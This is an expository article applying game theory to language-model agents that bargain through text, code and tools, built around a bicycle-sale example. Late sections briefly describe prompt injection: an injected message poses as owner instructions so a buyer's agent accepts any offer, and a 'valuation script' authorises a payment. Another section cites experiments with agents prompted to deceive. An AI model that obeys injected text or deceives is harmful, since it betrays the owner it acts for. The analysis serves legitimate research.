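# Game-theoretic analysis of language-model agents that act through free text, code and tool calls

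## What a game-theoretic analysis needs and what text-writing agents lack

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Economists use it to design auctions, biologists to explain contests between animals, and computer scientists to build programs that play poker and Go. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer work that applies it to language-model agents. Such an agent is a program built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It acts through what the model writes, which can be a message to another agent, code to run, or a tool call (a request to an outside service such as a search engine or a bank).

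Language-model agents already trade with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each had an agent that bought and sold personal belongings for them. The agents bargained in ordinary language with no fixed protocol and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. An analyst may want to predict how such agents will behave, or to guarantee that one of them cannot lose badly. For either purpose, standard game theory starts from a list of everything each player could do, and nobody can write that list for an agent that produces free text.

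### A small game solved in full

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions in every situation the player may face. If all players move once and simultaneously, a strategy is an action.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses matching pennies as the smallest game in which no pair of fixed moves is stable. Two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins a penny if the sides match, and Column wins it if they differ. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

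| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the other players do. If Row shows heads, Column's best response is tails. Row's best response to tails is tails, Column's best response to that is heads, and the cycle continues through all four cells. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. None of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium, because one player can always gain by switching.

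The players can also randomise. A mixed strategy is a random choice among strategies, and its support is the set of strategies it plays with positive probability. Suppose Row shows heads with probability p. Column's expected payoff is 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, and the two are equal only at p = ½. The same calculation with Row's payoffs shows that Column must also play heads with probability ½. When both players do this, heads and tails each give either player an expected payoff of 0, so neither can gain by switching to a pure strategy. Neither can gain by switching to another mixture either, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies. This is the game's only equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

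Matching pennies is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. The value of a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff one player can guarantee, provided it equals the lowest average payoff the other can hold that player to. The value of matching pennies is 0, because Row can guarantee an average of 0 by playing heads and tails with equal probability, and Column can hold Row to that average in the same way.

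If Row shows heads seven times in ten, Column's best response is always to show tails, and Row loses 0.4 of a penny per round on average. This shortfall from the game's value is the exploitability of Row's strategy. If Row instead shows heads 55 per cent of the time and Column plays an equal mixture, Column can gain 0.1 of a penny per round by switching to tails, while Row cannot gain anything by switching. This pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1, which means that no player can gain more than 0.1 by changing strategy alone.

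### A buyer's agent and a seller's agent

In Project Deal, a seller's agent got $65 for a broken folding bicycle when run by a stronger model and $38 when run by a weaker one. A simplified sale of this kind is a convenient test case. The seller's owner will accept $40 or more for a bicycle, the buyer's owner will pay up to $80, and each agent knows only its own owner's limit. At each turn, an agent sends a message of up to 100 tokens (the units in which a language model writes) and names a price. It may also call tools, for instance to look up recent sales or run a short valuation program. The negotiation ends when one side accepts or walks away. A sale at price p gives the seller p − 40 and the buyer 80 − p, and no sale gives both of them 0. The game is not zero-sum, because both sides prefer a sale at $65 to none.

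Older automated negotiators worked in settings without language, where a small set of moves covered everything they could do. One such system learned to bargain well under eBay's Best Offer rules. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) keeps a similar structured set of moves and adds free text as a parallel channel. The bicycle sale also combines the two. Its prices, whole dollars from 0 to 100, make 101 moves, but its possible messages are much harder to list.

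A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) lists about 100,000 for GPT-4, 200,000 for GPT-5 and 262,000 for Gemma 4, so 100,000 is a low round figure. With 100,000 choices for each of 100 tokens, there are (10^5)^100, or 10^500, full-length messages. Including shorter messages adds about one part in 100,000. GPT-5's vocabulary would give roughly 10^530.

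Most of these sequences are gibberish, and some print as the same text, but discarding the gibberish would still leave too many to list. If a writer had only ten sensible choices at each place, there would be 10^100 possible messages, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These counts cover only the opening message. With gibberish included, adding a reply of equal length brings the number of possible exchanges to 10^1000, and a strategy has to specify a reply to every opening.

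A game's size alone has not stopped programs from playing it well. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10^160 decision points and Go at about 10^170. Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, has an estimated 10^535 states, yet *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the program DeepNash reached third place among players on the Gravon platform. These figures cover positions across a whole game, whereas the figure of 10^500 for messages counts the moves available in a single turn. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, and the rules determine what each stone does and who has won. The value of a remark about the bicycle's tyres is not set by any rule, because it depends on how the other agent interprets the remark. The analyst can treat each token as a separate move,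 which reduces the choices per step to 100,000, but this makes the game up to a hundred times longer and doesn't change the number of possible messages.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

Hao and colleagues describe the action space of language agents as "combinatorial and open-ended", but they start from a definition of a game that gives each player a finite set of strategies. Whether the two conflict depends on what "open-ended" means. People use the word for three different conditions, and addressing one does little to address the others.

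The list may be finite but too long to write out. The bicycle sale is an example, provided that the number of turns and the tools' outputs are also limited. Nash's theorem then guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and the only difficulty is computing it. Deployed agents are in this position more often than it appears. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system for generating test environments for tool-using agents, relies on a related contrast between the effectively infinite range of situations that emails, tool outputs and conversation history can present to the agent and the environment itself, which consists of the contents of a few small mock databases.

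The list may also be infinite, because messages have no maximum length. Suppose each extra sentence praising the bicycle raised the price the buyer's agent would accept, but by smaller and smaller amounts, so that the price approached $80 without reaching it. The seller's agent would then have no best response, because it could improve any message by adding a sentence. An infinite zero-sum game can also lack a value, because the highest payoff one player can guarantee itself may be lower than the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. An analyst who drops the length limit therefore has to show that a solution exists before looking for one.

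An action can also be missing from the model because nobody thought of it. One agent in Project Deal offered a free day with its owner's dog, and after a long discussion another agent accepted. A model whose moves are prices for listed goods leaves out this offer. Game theorists call this unawareness, as distinct from being unsure whether a known action will be taken. A complete list of possible texts would include the offer, but in practice the analyst works from a much shorter list of moves with payoffs attached. Tool calls make the problem worse because the effect of a command depends on outside systems that the analyst may not know well. Neither more computing power nor an existence theorem helps, because the calculation still runs but solves a different game from the one the agents are playing.

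### What the theory does with the list

Computing an equilibrium uses the list directly. The standard method for a two-player zero-sum game is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. The program has one unknown probability for each of one player's strategies and one constraint for each of the opponent's. Matching pennies needs two of each, and the bicycle sale would need at least 10^500 of each even if it were zero-sum. The method also requires payoffs for every pair of strategies. A table with only 1,000 opening messages on each side has a million cells, and each cell needs at least one simulated conversation, usually several, because a model's replies vary from run to run.

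Finding a best response also requires the list, since the definition compares a strategy with every alternative. An exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree, which Timbers and colleagues point out is infeasible in no-limit poker. A search can be used instead. Any response it finds proves that the strategy is exploitable by at least that much, but finding nothing proves little. Timbers and colleagues trained a program to exploit deliberately bad players in a simplified poker game where they could calculate the true exploitability. Against a player who always calls, the program found responses worth 1.61 big blinds (a standard bet) per game, summed over both seats, when 2.33 were available. It missed almost a third of the possible gain even though the weakness was obvious, while a simpler search with a hand-written poker rule found nearly all of it. With free text, the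 true figure is unknown, so nobody can tell how much a search has missed.

A strategy's worst-case guarantee is its minimum payoff over everything the opponent might do, so leaving out some of the opponent's moves can overstate the guarantee but never understate it. In matching pennies, for example, Row's equal mixture of heads and tails guarantees an expected payoff of 0. If Column can also stand the coin on its edge, and that move always wins Row's penny, the guarantee and the value of the game both fall to −1. An analyst could not have predicted either change from the original table. Likewise, an ε computed from a short list of deviations is only a lower bound on the most that some player could gain by changing strategy, and a guarantee needs an upper bound.

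### Short lists and what they leave out

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Active Alignment* why populations of language models are hard to analyze as games. In their account, an agent's action is best seen as a policy that takes a prompt and the history so far and returns probabilities over token sequences. The resulting "enormous, implicitly represented strategy space" exists only through the model that generates the text. Payoffs usually depend on many turns of persuasion or bargaining, so evaluating even one combination of strategies takes a lot of computation. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, which suggests that no fast general method exists, even for games whose payoffs fit in a table.

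Researchers commonly get around these problems by choosing a short list of strategies themselves. Wang and colleagues mention tones, rhetorical styles and settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They object that the resulting equilibria "may offer limited leverage" for predicting what a system will do, or for designing interventions that still work outside the chosen set. Their own substitute, mixtures of the views of human subpopulations, is a richer list, but still one that researchers choose. In the bicycle sale, an analyst might allow each agent either a friendly or a firm tone and find that it is an equilibrium for both to be firm. This shows only that neither agent gains by switching to a friendly tone. The seller's agent might still do better by looking up last month's sales and quoting them.

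Wang and colleagues argue this point without testing it, but evidence from Project Deal supports it. Some owners in that market told their agents to bargain aggressively. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on the price after adjusting for those owners' higher asking prices. The choice of language model did matter. The stronger model earned sellers an average of $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45, in a market with a median price of $12. A game-theoretic model of that market with tone as its only strategy would have captured a choice with no detectable effect and missed the choice of language model. The sample was small, though, and the result does not show that tone never matters.

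*The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly, using games such as Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles talk and then vote. Earlier agents, it notes, mostly choose from a limited set of candidate moves because equilibria over free-form language are intractable. Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained a small model to reword what an existing agent was about to say so that it would sway the next speaker. The best earlier Werewolf agent, which picks from a finite set of strategies made by clustering, won 38.6 per cent of its games alone and 44.7 per cent with the rewording. The best earlier agents in two similar games rose from 57.4 to 61.3 per cent and from 48.5 to 51.5. The gains are modest and come from 500 matches per game, but all three agents won more often with the rewording. The Werewolf agent's strategies did not fix its exact wording, and that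 wording seems to have affected who won.

Listing more strategies would not solve this problem. As Garrido-Merchán notes in a catalogue of open problems, researchers can already estimate and solve a payoff table for agents that differ in their prompts. But they have no description of the whole strategy space those prompts come from, so they cannot know how much an equilibrium among the sampled strategies reveals about the rest.

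## Choosing what counts as a strategy

Several decisions affect the price of the bicycle. The seller's owner picks a language model and writes its instructions, a developer may build a program around the model, and the model then writes the messages. An analyst can treat any of these decisions as the strategy and hold the others fixed. The choice matters because an equilibrium rules out gains only from the kind of change the analyst has modelled.

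| Strategy | Who chooses it | Number of options | What the other side sees | Changes the game leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The agent, at every turn | About 10^500 in the bicycle sale | The message itself | A change of policy across many conversations at once |
| Prompt | The owner, beforehand | A short list in practice | Only the resulting messages | Any behaviour that no listed prompt produces |
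| Program | A developer, or a model that writes code | Unlimited unless the rules cap the length | The source code, if the players exchange it | Running different code from the code shown |
| Model | The person or company deploying the agent | A handful to a few dozen | Usually only its behaviour | New prompts, tools or training for the same model |

### Messages and prompts

In a game over messages, every message an agent could send counts as an action. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena in which language models play social and strategic games against each other, defines its action space as every token sequence a model can generate. The game engine accepts only some of these sequences as legal moves, and error rules deal with the rest. In open conversation there are still too many legal messages to list, so analysts who model the game at this level usually group messages into classes.

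Prompts are easier to handle. An owner writes one before the negotiation starts, as entrants do in competitions between negotiation prompts, and the model does the rest. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, builds a theory on this choice. Player A picks a prompt x from one set and player D picks a prompt y from another. A's model, with fixed parameters θ, combines the prompt with A's information I and returns a probability for each action a:

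μ(a) = P(a | I, x, θ)

D's model does the same with y. A pair of prompts is an equilibrium if neither player can raise their expected payoff by switching to another prompt in their set. The players choose only their prompts, and running the models then determines their actions.

Zhu's example is rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each player has two prompts, and Zhu stipulates how the model plays under each.

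| Prompt | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: exploit the opponent's bias | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A: choose uniformly | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D: randomise | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D: counter the last move | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Suppose A's prompt is to exploit and D's is to counter. Against D's mixture, rock earns A 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, paper earns 0 and scissors earns 0.1. A plays rock and scissors equally often, so A's expected payoff is 0. The other three pairs of prompts also pay 0, because a uniform player breaks even against anyone. Neither player can gain by switching prompts, so the pair is an equilibrium. (Zhu prints a payoff of 0.075 for this pair, which is an arithmetic slip. If it were right, D would gain by switching to the randomising prompt and the pair would not be an equilibrium.)

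The same behaviour is far from an equilibrium over actions. A plays paper 60 per cent of the time, so D could always play scissors and win an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round. A could gain 0.1 in the same way. The pair is stable only because neither player has a prompt that produces "always scissors". It is an exact equilibrium over prompts, but over actions it is an ε-equilibrium only for ε of 0.4 or more.

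Zhu also proves that, against a fixed opponent, the best prompt never yields a higher payoff than the best mixture of actions, because every prompt produces a mixture of actions but no prompt on the list produces many of the possible mixtures. Adding prompts to the list can narrow that gap, but it doesn't always help a player in a game, because the opponent may respond to the new options. With three actions, anyone can check a prompt equilibrium by computing the best response over actions. Nobody can run that check in the bicycle sale, so a gap like the 0.4 would go unnoticed.

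In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) studied a game in which players choose prompts, and measured its payoffs rather than assuming them. The underlying game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A user chose an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and GPT-4o wrote a strategy with that attitude for a 1,000-round game and converted it to code.

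With a plain prompt, an aggressive strategy earned 1.81 per round against an aggressive opponent, while cooperative and neutral strategies each earned 1.55. Two aggressive users would therefore both stay aggressive. When GPT-4o first criticised and revised each strategy, the payoffs against an aggressive opponent became 2.20 for aggressive, 2.53 for cooperative and 2.55 for neutral, and the aggressive equilibrium disappeared. The users' three options kept the same names, and only the procedure that turned an attitude into behaviour changed. An analyst of the users' choice would normally treat that procedure as fixed. An equilibrium over prompts holds for one model and one way of running it, and has to be measured again when either changes.

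Wang and colleagues replace the list of prompts with a continuous choice. They train a separate model on each human subpopulation's opinions. A player's strategy is a set of weights that sum to 1, and the player's replies follow the weighted average of these models. In their social-media game, players gain from appealing to large groups and lose from inconsistency or from resembling other players. Any equilibrium that gives every group some weight solves a system of linear equations, so the method can handle many players. But each player's weights are the same for every topic, so the game cannot represent an account that courts one group on taxes and another on immigration.

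### Programs that read each other

Players usually keep their prompts private, but in an open-source game each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other player's program before it acts. A program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a Nash equilibrium over the submitted programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

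Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the remaining CliqueBot reads its code and defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, though not an equilibrium of the original game. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because two programs that always defect are best responses to each other.

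Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that CliqueBot is fragile, because a rewritten program that behaves identically no longer matches. DupocBot avoids this by searching for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if not, so no opponent can exploit it. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when the length limit is large enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other does. Proofs about arbitrary code written by an adversary are much harder to find. Glass recounts that in a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

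In Glass's own game, each strategy is a short prose document instead of code. A language model reads both players' documents and decides whether one player shares a sum of money with the other or keeps it all. Of nine documents, the seven whose decisions depended on the other player's document all scored higher than the one that always shared, and the one that always kept the money came last. Cooperation can survive a change of wording because the model reads for meaning, but the model can also misread a document.

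Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play open-source games. In the first test, models read the source code of 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84.2 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Across models, strategies that randomise were harder to predict.

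Next, pairs of Kimi K2 agents wrote programs for ten successive matches. In each match the programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins at the other's expense. Before rewriting its program, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The prompts set one of three aims: to maximise payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so using deception where it helped.

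The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but did not score substantially more than their opponents. Agents responded to what they read, since a GPT-4o judge classed only 9.9 per cent of the rewrites as unrelated to the opponent's last program. But the programs themselves inspected the opponent's code mainly in the first match, and after that they relied mostly on the history of moves. A program that ignores its opponent's code is playing the ordinary iterated game, so the cooperation in later matches is weak evidence for the mechanism behind CliqueBot.

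Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated evolution with replicator dynamics, a model in which types that earn more than the average become more common. Plain payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while the cooperative and deceptive types were each stable in the prisoner's dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three prompts. A program that none of those prompts produced could still beat the winners. It is at least possible to search for such a program, because a language model can write a new program in reply to one it has read.

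All of this depends on the players seeing each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. If the programs learn nothing from this information, the game reduces to the original one and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma disappears. In their experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much cooperation replicator dynamics selected.

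Players can also commit themselves without showing any code. In Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026), players may delegate their move to a mediator whose full plan is public and depends on who else delegates. Without such help, six language models defected throughout in one-shot social dilemmas. *CoopEval* tested four mechanisms, of which mediation and binding contracts were the most effective. Delegating is just another action, but an analyst who left it off the list would have predicted defection.

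### The deployed model as the strategy

People and companies that deploy agents often make only one strategic decision, the choice of model. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) treats that choice as a game between deployers, played on top of the game between their agents. Every round, each deployer picks a model from its portfolio, without ever learning which model the opponent picked. The experiments used five standard games and ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

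Closely related models behaved as quite different strategies. In Chicken, where each player either dares or yields and both do badly if both dare, the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3- and 30-billion versions never dared. The 3-billion version had the highest score in Chicken and in a sealed-bid auction, but scored only 26 out of 100 in a game between two competing producers, where Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score, 48.9. Size correlated only weakly with success. An analyst therefore can't infer a model's strategic behaviour from its family or general ability, and has to measure it in the game at hand.

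This game is the smallest of the four, with ten options per side, and also the coarsest. A deployer who keeps the same model but rewrites its prompt has not changed strategy in this game. Mammadli and colleagues also limited their agents to moves that a program could parse and left free conversation for later work, so their rankings provide little evidence about which model would be the more persuasive seller.

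### When one model advises many players

A popular model may advise thousands of people who then interact with each other. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) treat the providers of such models as the players. Each provider tells its clients how to play, the clients are randomly matched in many copies of a base game, and a provider's payoff is the total its clients earn.

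This doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes of the base game if every provider advises clients in only one role, for instance only buyers or only sellers. A provider's clients then never face each other, so its instructions can't change what they are up against. Every action it recommends must therefore be a best response to the rest of the population, as in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The result changes when a provider serves both roles. Shaki and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −5 and the defector gets 0. One provider advises 90 per cent of the clients in each role and another advises 10 per cent. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so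 defection would mostly hurt its own clients. They average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators, so they average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. By contrast, the larger provider does better in a game that rewards siding with the majority.

Far more outcomes become possible if the providers interact repeatedly and are patient enough. Shaki and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria can then sustain almost any achievable set of payoffs that gives each provider more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This holds even though no provider can see which rival advised a given client. Because the model rules out so few outcomes, it is of little help in predicting which one will occur. The theorem also assumes that clients follow their instructions and that providers maximise their clients' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues present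 this scenario as a possible future, not as a description of current products.

### From a verbal description to a game tree

Every level of analysis requires someone to write down the players, moves and payoffs, and language models can now do some of this. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) presents GameInterpreter, which turns a description in ordinary language into a game tree. A game tree shows the moves in order, and its information sets group the points that a player cannot tell apart, such as positions that differ only in the opponent's hidden card. GameInterpreter first prompts a language model to identify the information sets, then to write code that builds the whole tree. It returns any error messages to the model for correction. Standard software can then compute the tree's equilibria.

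The test set had 18 games, the largest a simplified poker with 25 decision points. GPT-4o produced a correct tree at least once in five attempts for all 18 games, and on all five attempts for 11. Without the separate step for information sets, it succeeded at least once on only 9. On another 112 descriptions, nearly all for games with two players and two moves each, the system was always right by the second attempt.

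"Correct" here means that the tree matched the description, which Deng and colleagues checked by hand. Nobody tested whether the description covered everything the players could do. A textbook game doesn't need that test because its description defines the game, but no description defines a real negotiation. If a summary of the bicycle sale mentioned only prices, acceptance and walking away, a perfect translator would produce a tree with only those moves, leaving out looking up recent sales or offering a free day with the owner's dog. A stronger language model would translate longer descriptions, but it would still leave out any moves they didn't mention. Deng and colleagues note that Daskalakis and colleagues, working with stories, asked language models to add choices that the characters could have made but didn't. This can add moves the writer missed, but it gives no way to tell when the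 list is complete.

### Choosing a level for the bicycle sale

A strategy in the game should be something a party to the sale chooses. The seller's owner picks a model and a prompt once and does not steer individual messages. If the owner wants to know what to pick, the natural strategies are pairs of a model and a prompt. Ten models with ten prompts each give 100 options a side and 10,000 pairings. In single-round games, Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 runs per pairing before extra runs stopped revealing new differences between models. At that rate, the full table takes 1.5 million negotiations, and using one prompt per model reduces this to 15,000. Project Deal gives some support for using one prompt per model, because the choice of model affected prices there and instructions to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect.

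The level at which strategies are defined also has to fit what the agents can see. The bicycle agents see each other's messages and prices but not each other's code, so a program equilibrium would assume commitments that neither side could verify. If a marketplace published each agent's code and proved that the agent was running it, open-source games would become the right model.

The analyst should also find out whether the same provider serves both the buyer and the seller. If it does, and it maximises its clients' total payoff, it would want the bicycle to sell but be indifferent to the price, because the two sides' gains add up to $40 at any price. A model with two opposed bargainers would then mispredict the price.

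The choice also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Short lists of strategies for both sides may be enough to predict how ordinary owners' agents will trade, if the lists match what owners actually do. A developer who wants to guarantee a minimum result for the seller can't rely on a short list for the buyer, because a hostile buyer may send any text. The developer can still keep the seller's list short, because the only risk of leaving out some of the seller's options is that the best guarantee will be lower. The analysis can therefore define strategies at a different level for each side, with a few prompts for the seller and every possible message for the buyer.

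## Deciding whether conversation has to be modelled

There is a strong argument that a game can model a buyer's agent that may send any text without including all 10^500 possible messages. The payoffs in the bicycle sale depend only on whether the bicycle changes hands and at what price, so a message matters only if it changes what one of the agents then does. Economists call messages cheap talk if they bind nobody and affect payoffs only through the receiver's later actions. The sales patter around an offer of $60 is cheap talk, but the offer itself is not if the other agent can accept it and hold the sender to it.

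If all but a few actions are cheap talk, an analyst can work out every outcome that conversation could produce without listing any messages. Gerardi (2002), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, points out that although players can exchange messages in infinitely many ways, a finite number of linear inequalities describes all the outcomes they can achieve.

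### A mediator in place of the conversation

The method replaces the conversation with an imaginary mediator. Each player has a type, meaning whatever it knows that the others don't, such as its owner's price limit. Vida and Forges (2011) set out the steps in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*. Each player learns its type and privately reports a type to the mediator, truthfully or not. The mediator picks a combination of actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the reports, and privately recommends to each player its action in that combination. The players are free to ignore the recommendations. A communication equilibrium is a set of these probabilities under which no player gains by misreporting, disobeying or both, provided the others report honestly and obey.

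Any equilibrium of any conversation corresponds to a mediator of this kind. The mediator runs the players' conversation strategies on the types they report, then tells each player the action its strategy arrives at. A buyer's agent can't gain by reporting a false limit to this mediator, because it could have made the same gain in the real conversation by talking as an agent with that limit would, and the equilibrium rules out such gains. This argument is called the revelation principle, and its general form comes from Forges (1986), in *An approach to communication equilibria*, and Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*. Myerson's version covers games with several stages, such as haggling that alternates talk and binding offers.

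With two players, the condition for one of them reads as follows. Let t be the player's true type and s the other player's. Let q(a, b | t, s) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to this player and b to the other when they report t and s, let p(s | t) be this player's belief about the other's type, and let u be its payoff. Then for every true type t, every possible report t′ and every rule r that turns a recommended action into a played one:

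Σ p(s | t) q(a, b | t, s) u(t, s, a, b) ≥ Σ p(s | t) q(a, b | t′, s) u(t, s, r(a), b)

Both sums run over s, a and b. The left side is the payoff from honesty and obedience, and the right side is the payoff from reporting t′ and then following r. The probabilities q are the only unknowns and are never multiplied together, so the inequalities are linear. A player with T types and A actions has T² × A^A such inequalities.

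### A bicycle that may be faulty

Suppose the seller's agent knows whether the bicycle is sound or faulty, and the two are equally likely. The only decision is whether the buyer's agent pays a fixed price of $60. A sound bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer and a faulty one $30, while the seller values either at $40. If the bicycle is sold, the seller gains $20 in both cases, and the buyer gains $20 if it is sound and loses $30 if it is faulty. Let x be the probability that the mediator recommends buying after the report "sound", and y the probability after "faulty".

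The seller has two types and no action to choose, which makes four inequalities. The buyer has one type and two actions, which also makes four. Three of the eight compare honest, obedient play with itself and are always true. An obedient buyer expects ½ × 20x − ½ × 30y = 10x − 15y, so the other five are:

| Player | Temptation | Inequality that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of a sound bicycle | Report it as faulty | 20x ≥ 20y |
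| Seller of a faulty bicycle | Report it as sound | 20y ≥ 20x |
| Buyer | Never buy | 10x − 15y ≥ 0 |
| Buyer | Always buy | 10x − 15y ≥ −5 |
| Buyer | Do the opposite of the recommendation | 10x − 15y ≥ −5 − (10x − 15y) |

The seller's two inequalities imply x = y. The buyer's first inequality then becomes −5x ≥ 0, so x and y are both 0 and the bicycle never sells. No message of any length can change this, because the seller of a faulty bicycle would send whatever text persuades buyers that a bicycle is sound.

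The number of inequalities grows with the number of types and actions, not with the number of messages. Suppose two agents with private limits talk and then each name one price, where limits and prices run from $0 to $100 in steps of $10. The formula gives about 3.5 × 10^13 inequalities per player. An equivalent version that checks each recommended action separately needs about 11^4, or 14,641, per player and a similar number of unknowns, and standard software can solve a linear program of that size.

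### When a message does more than inform

The argument assumes that a message can change only what the receiver believes, that the receiver chooses its best action given those beliefs, and that nothing it reads changes how it makes decisions. These assumptions are mild for a textbook player, but an agent that runs code, calls tools and takes instructions in plain text can violate all of them.

A message may contain a program. If the buyer's agent runs a "valuation script" sent by the seller's agent, and the script also authorises a payment, then sending it was a move with direct consequences. The payoffs depend on which program the message contains, so the analyst again faces a set of texts that can't be listed. Exchanging code can also create commitments that talk can't. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but no communication equilibrium of that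 game includes any cooperation.

A tool call can provide evidence for a claim. Suppose the seller's agent can fetch a signed inspection report that exists only for sound bicycles. The seller of a faulty bicycle can no longer pass it off as sound, so the inequality 20y ≥ 20x no longer applies. The values x = 1 and y = 0 satisfy all the others, so sound bicycles can now sell. The version of the mediator for this case is called a certification equilibrium, in which the messages a player can send depend on what it knows. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, show that, under a condition on which types can imitate which, the best such equilibrium can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The analyst still has to know what each tool can prove. A tool that also does something, such as placing an order, adds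 an action to the game.

The hardest failure to repair occurs when text changes how the receiver decides. Language models take instructions and information through the same channel, so a message can pose as an instruction from the agent's owner, an attack known as prompt injection. If such a message makes the buyer's agent accept any offer, the seller can sell a faulty bicycle for $60 and the buyer loses $30, an outcome that the inequalities rule out. Whether the attack works depends on its exact wording, so the game-theoretic model has to include the wording again. Letting the buyer's agent see only prices would prevent the attack, but it would also eliminate the conversation.

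### A range of outcomes

Even when every assumption holds, the inequalities show which outcomes could be stable, but not which one will occur. How much this matters depends on the game. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) uses four games in which two players each choose A or B. Neither player has private information, so only the obedience inequalities remain, and communication equilibrium reduces to correlated equilibrium. The last column below gives the share of A moves, across both players, that the inequalities allow in a single round.

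| Game | Payoff from A against A | A against B | B against A | B against B | Possible share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 25–60% |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0–100% |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and Harmony, one action is better whatever the other player does, so talk can't change what optimising players do. In Stag Hunt, the better action depends on what each player expects the other to do, so the payoff inequalities rule out almost nothing. A player who expects the other to choose A gets 5 from A and 3 from B, while one who expects B gets 0 from A and 1 from B. Adding a communication channel never removes an equilibrium of the game without communication either, because the players can ignore everything said.

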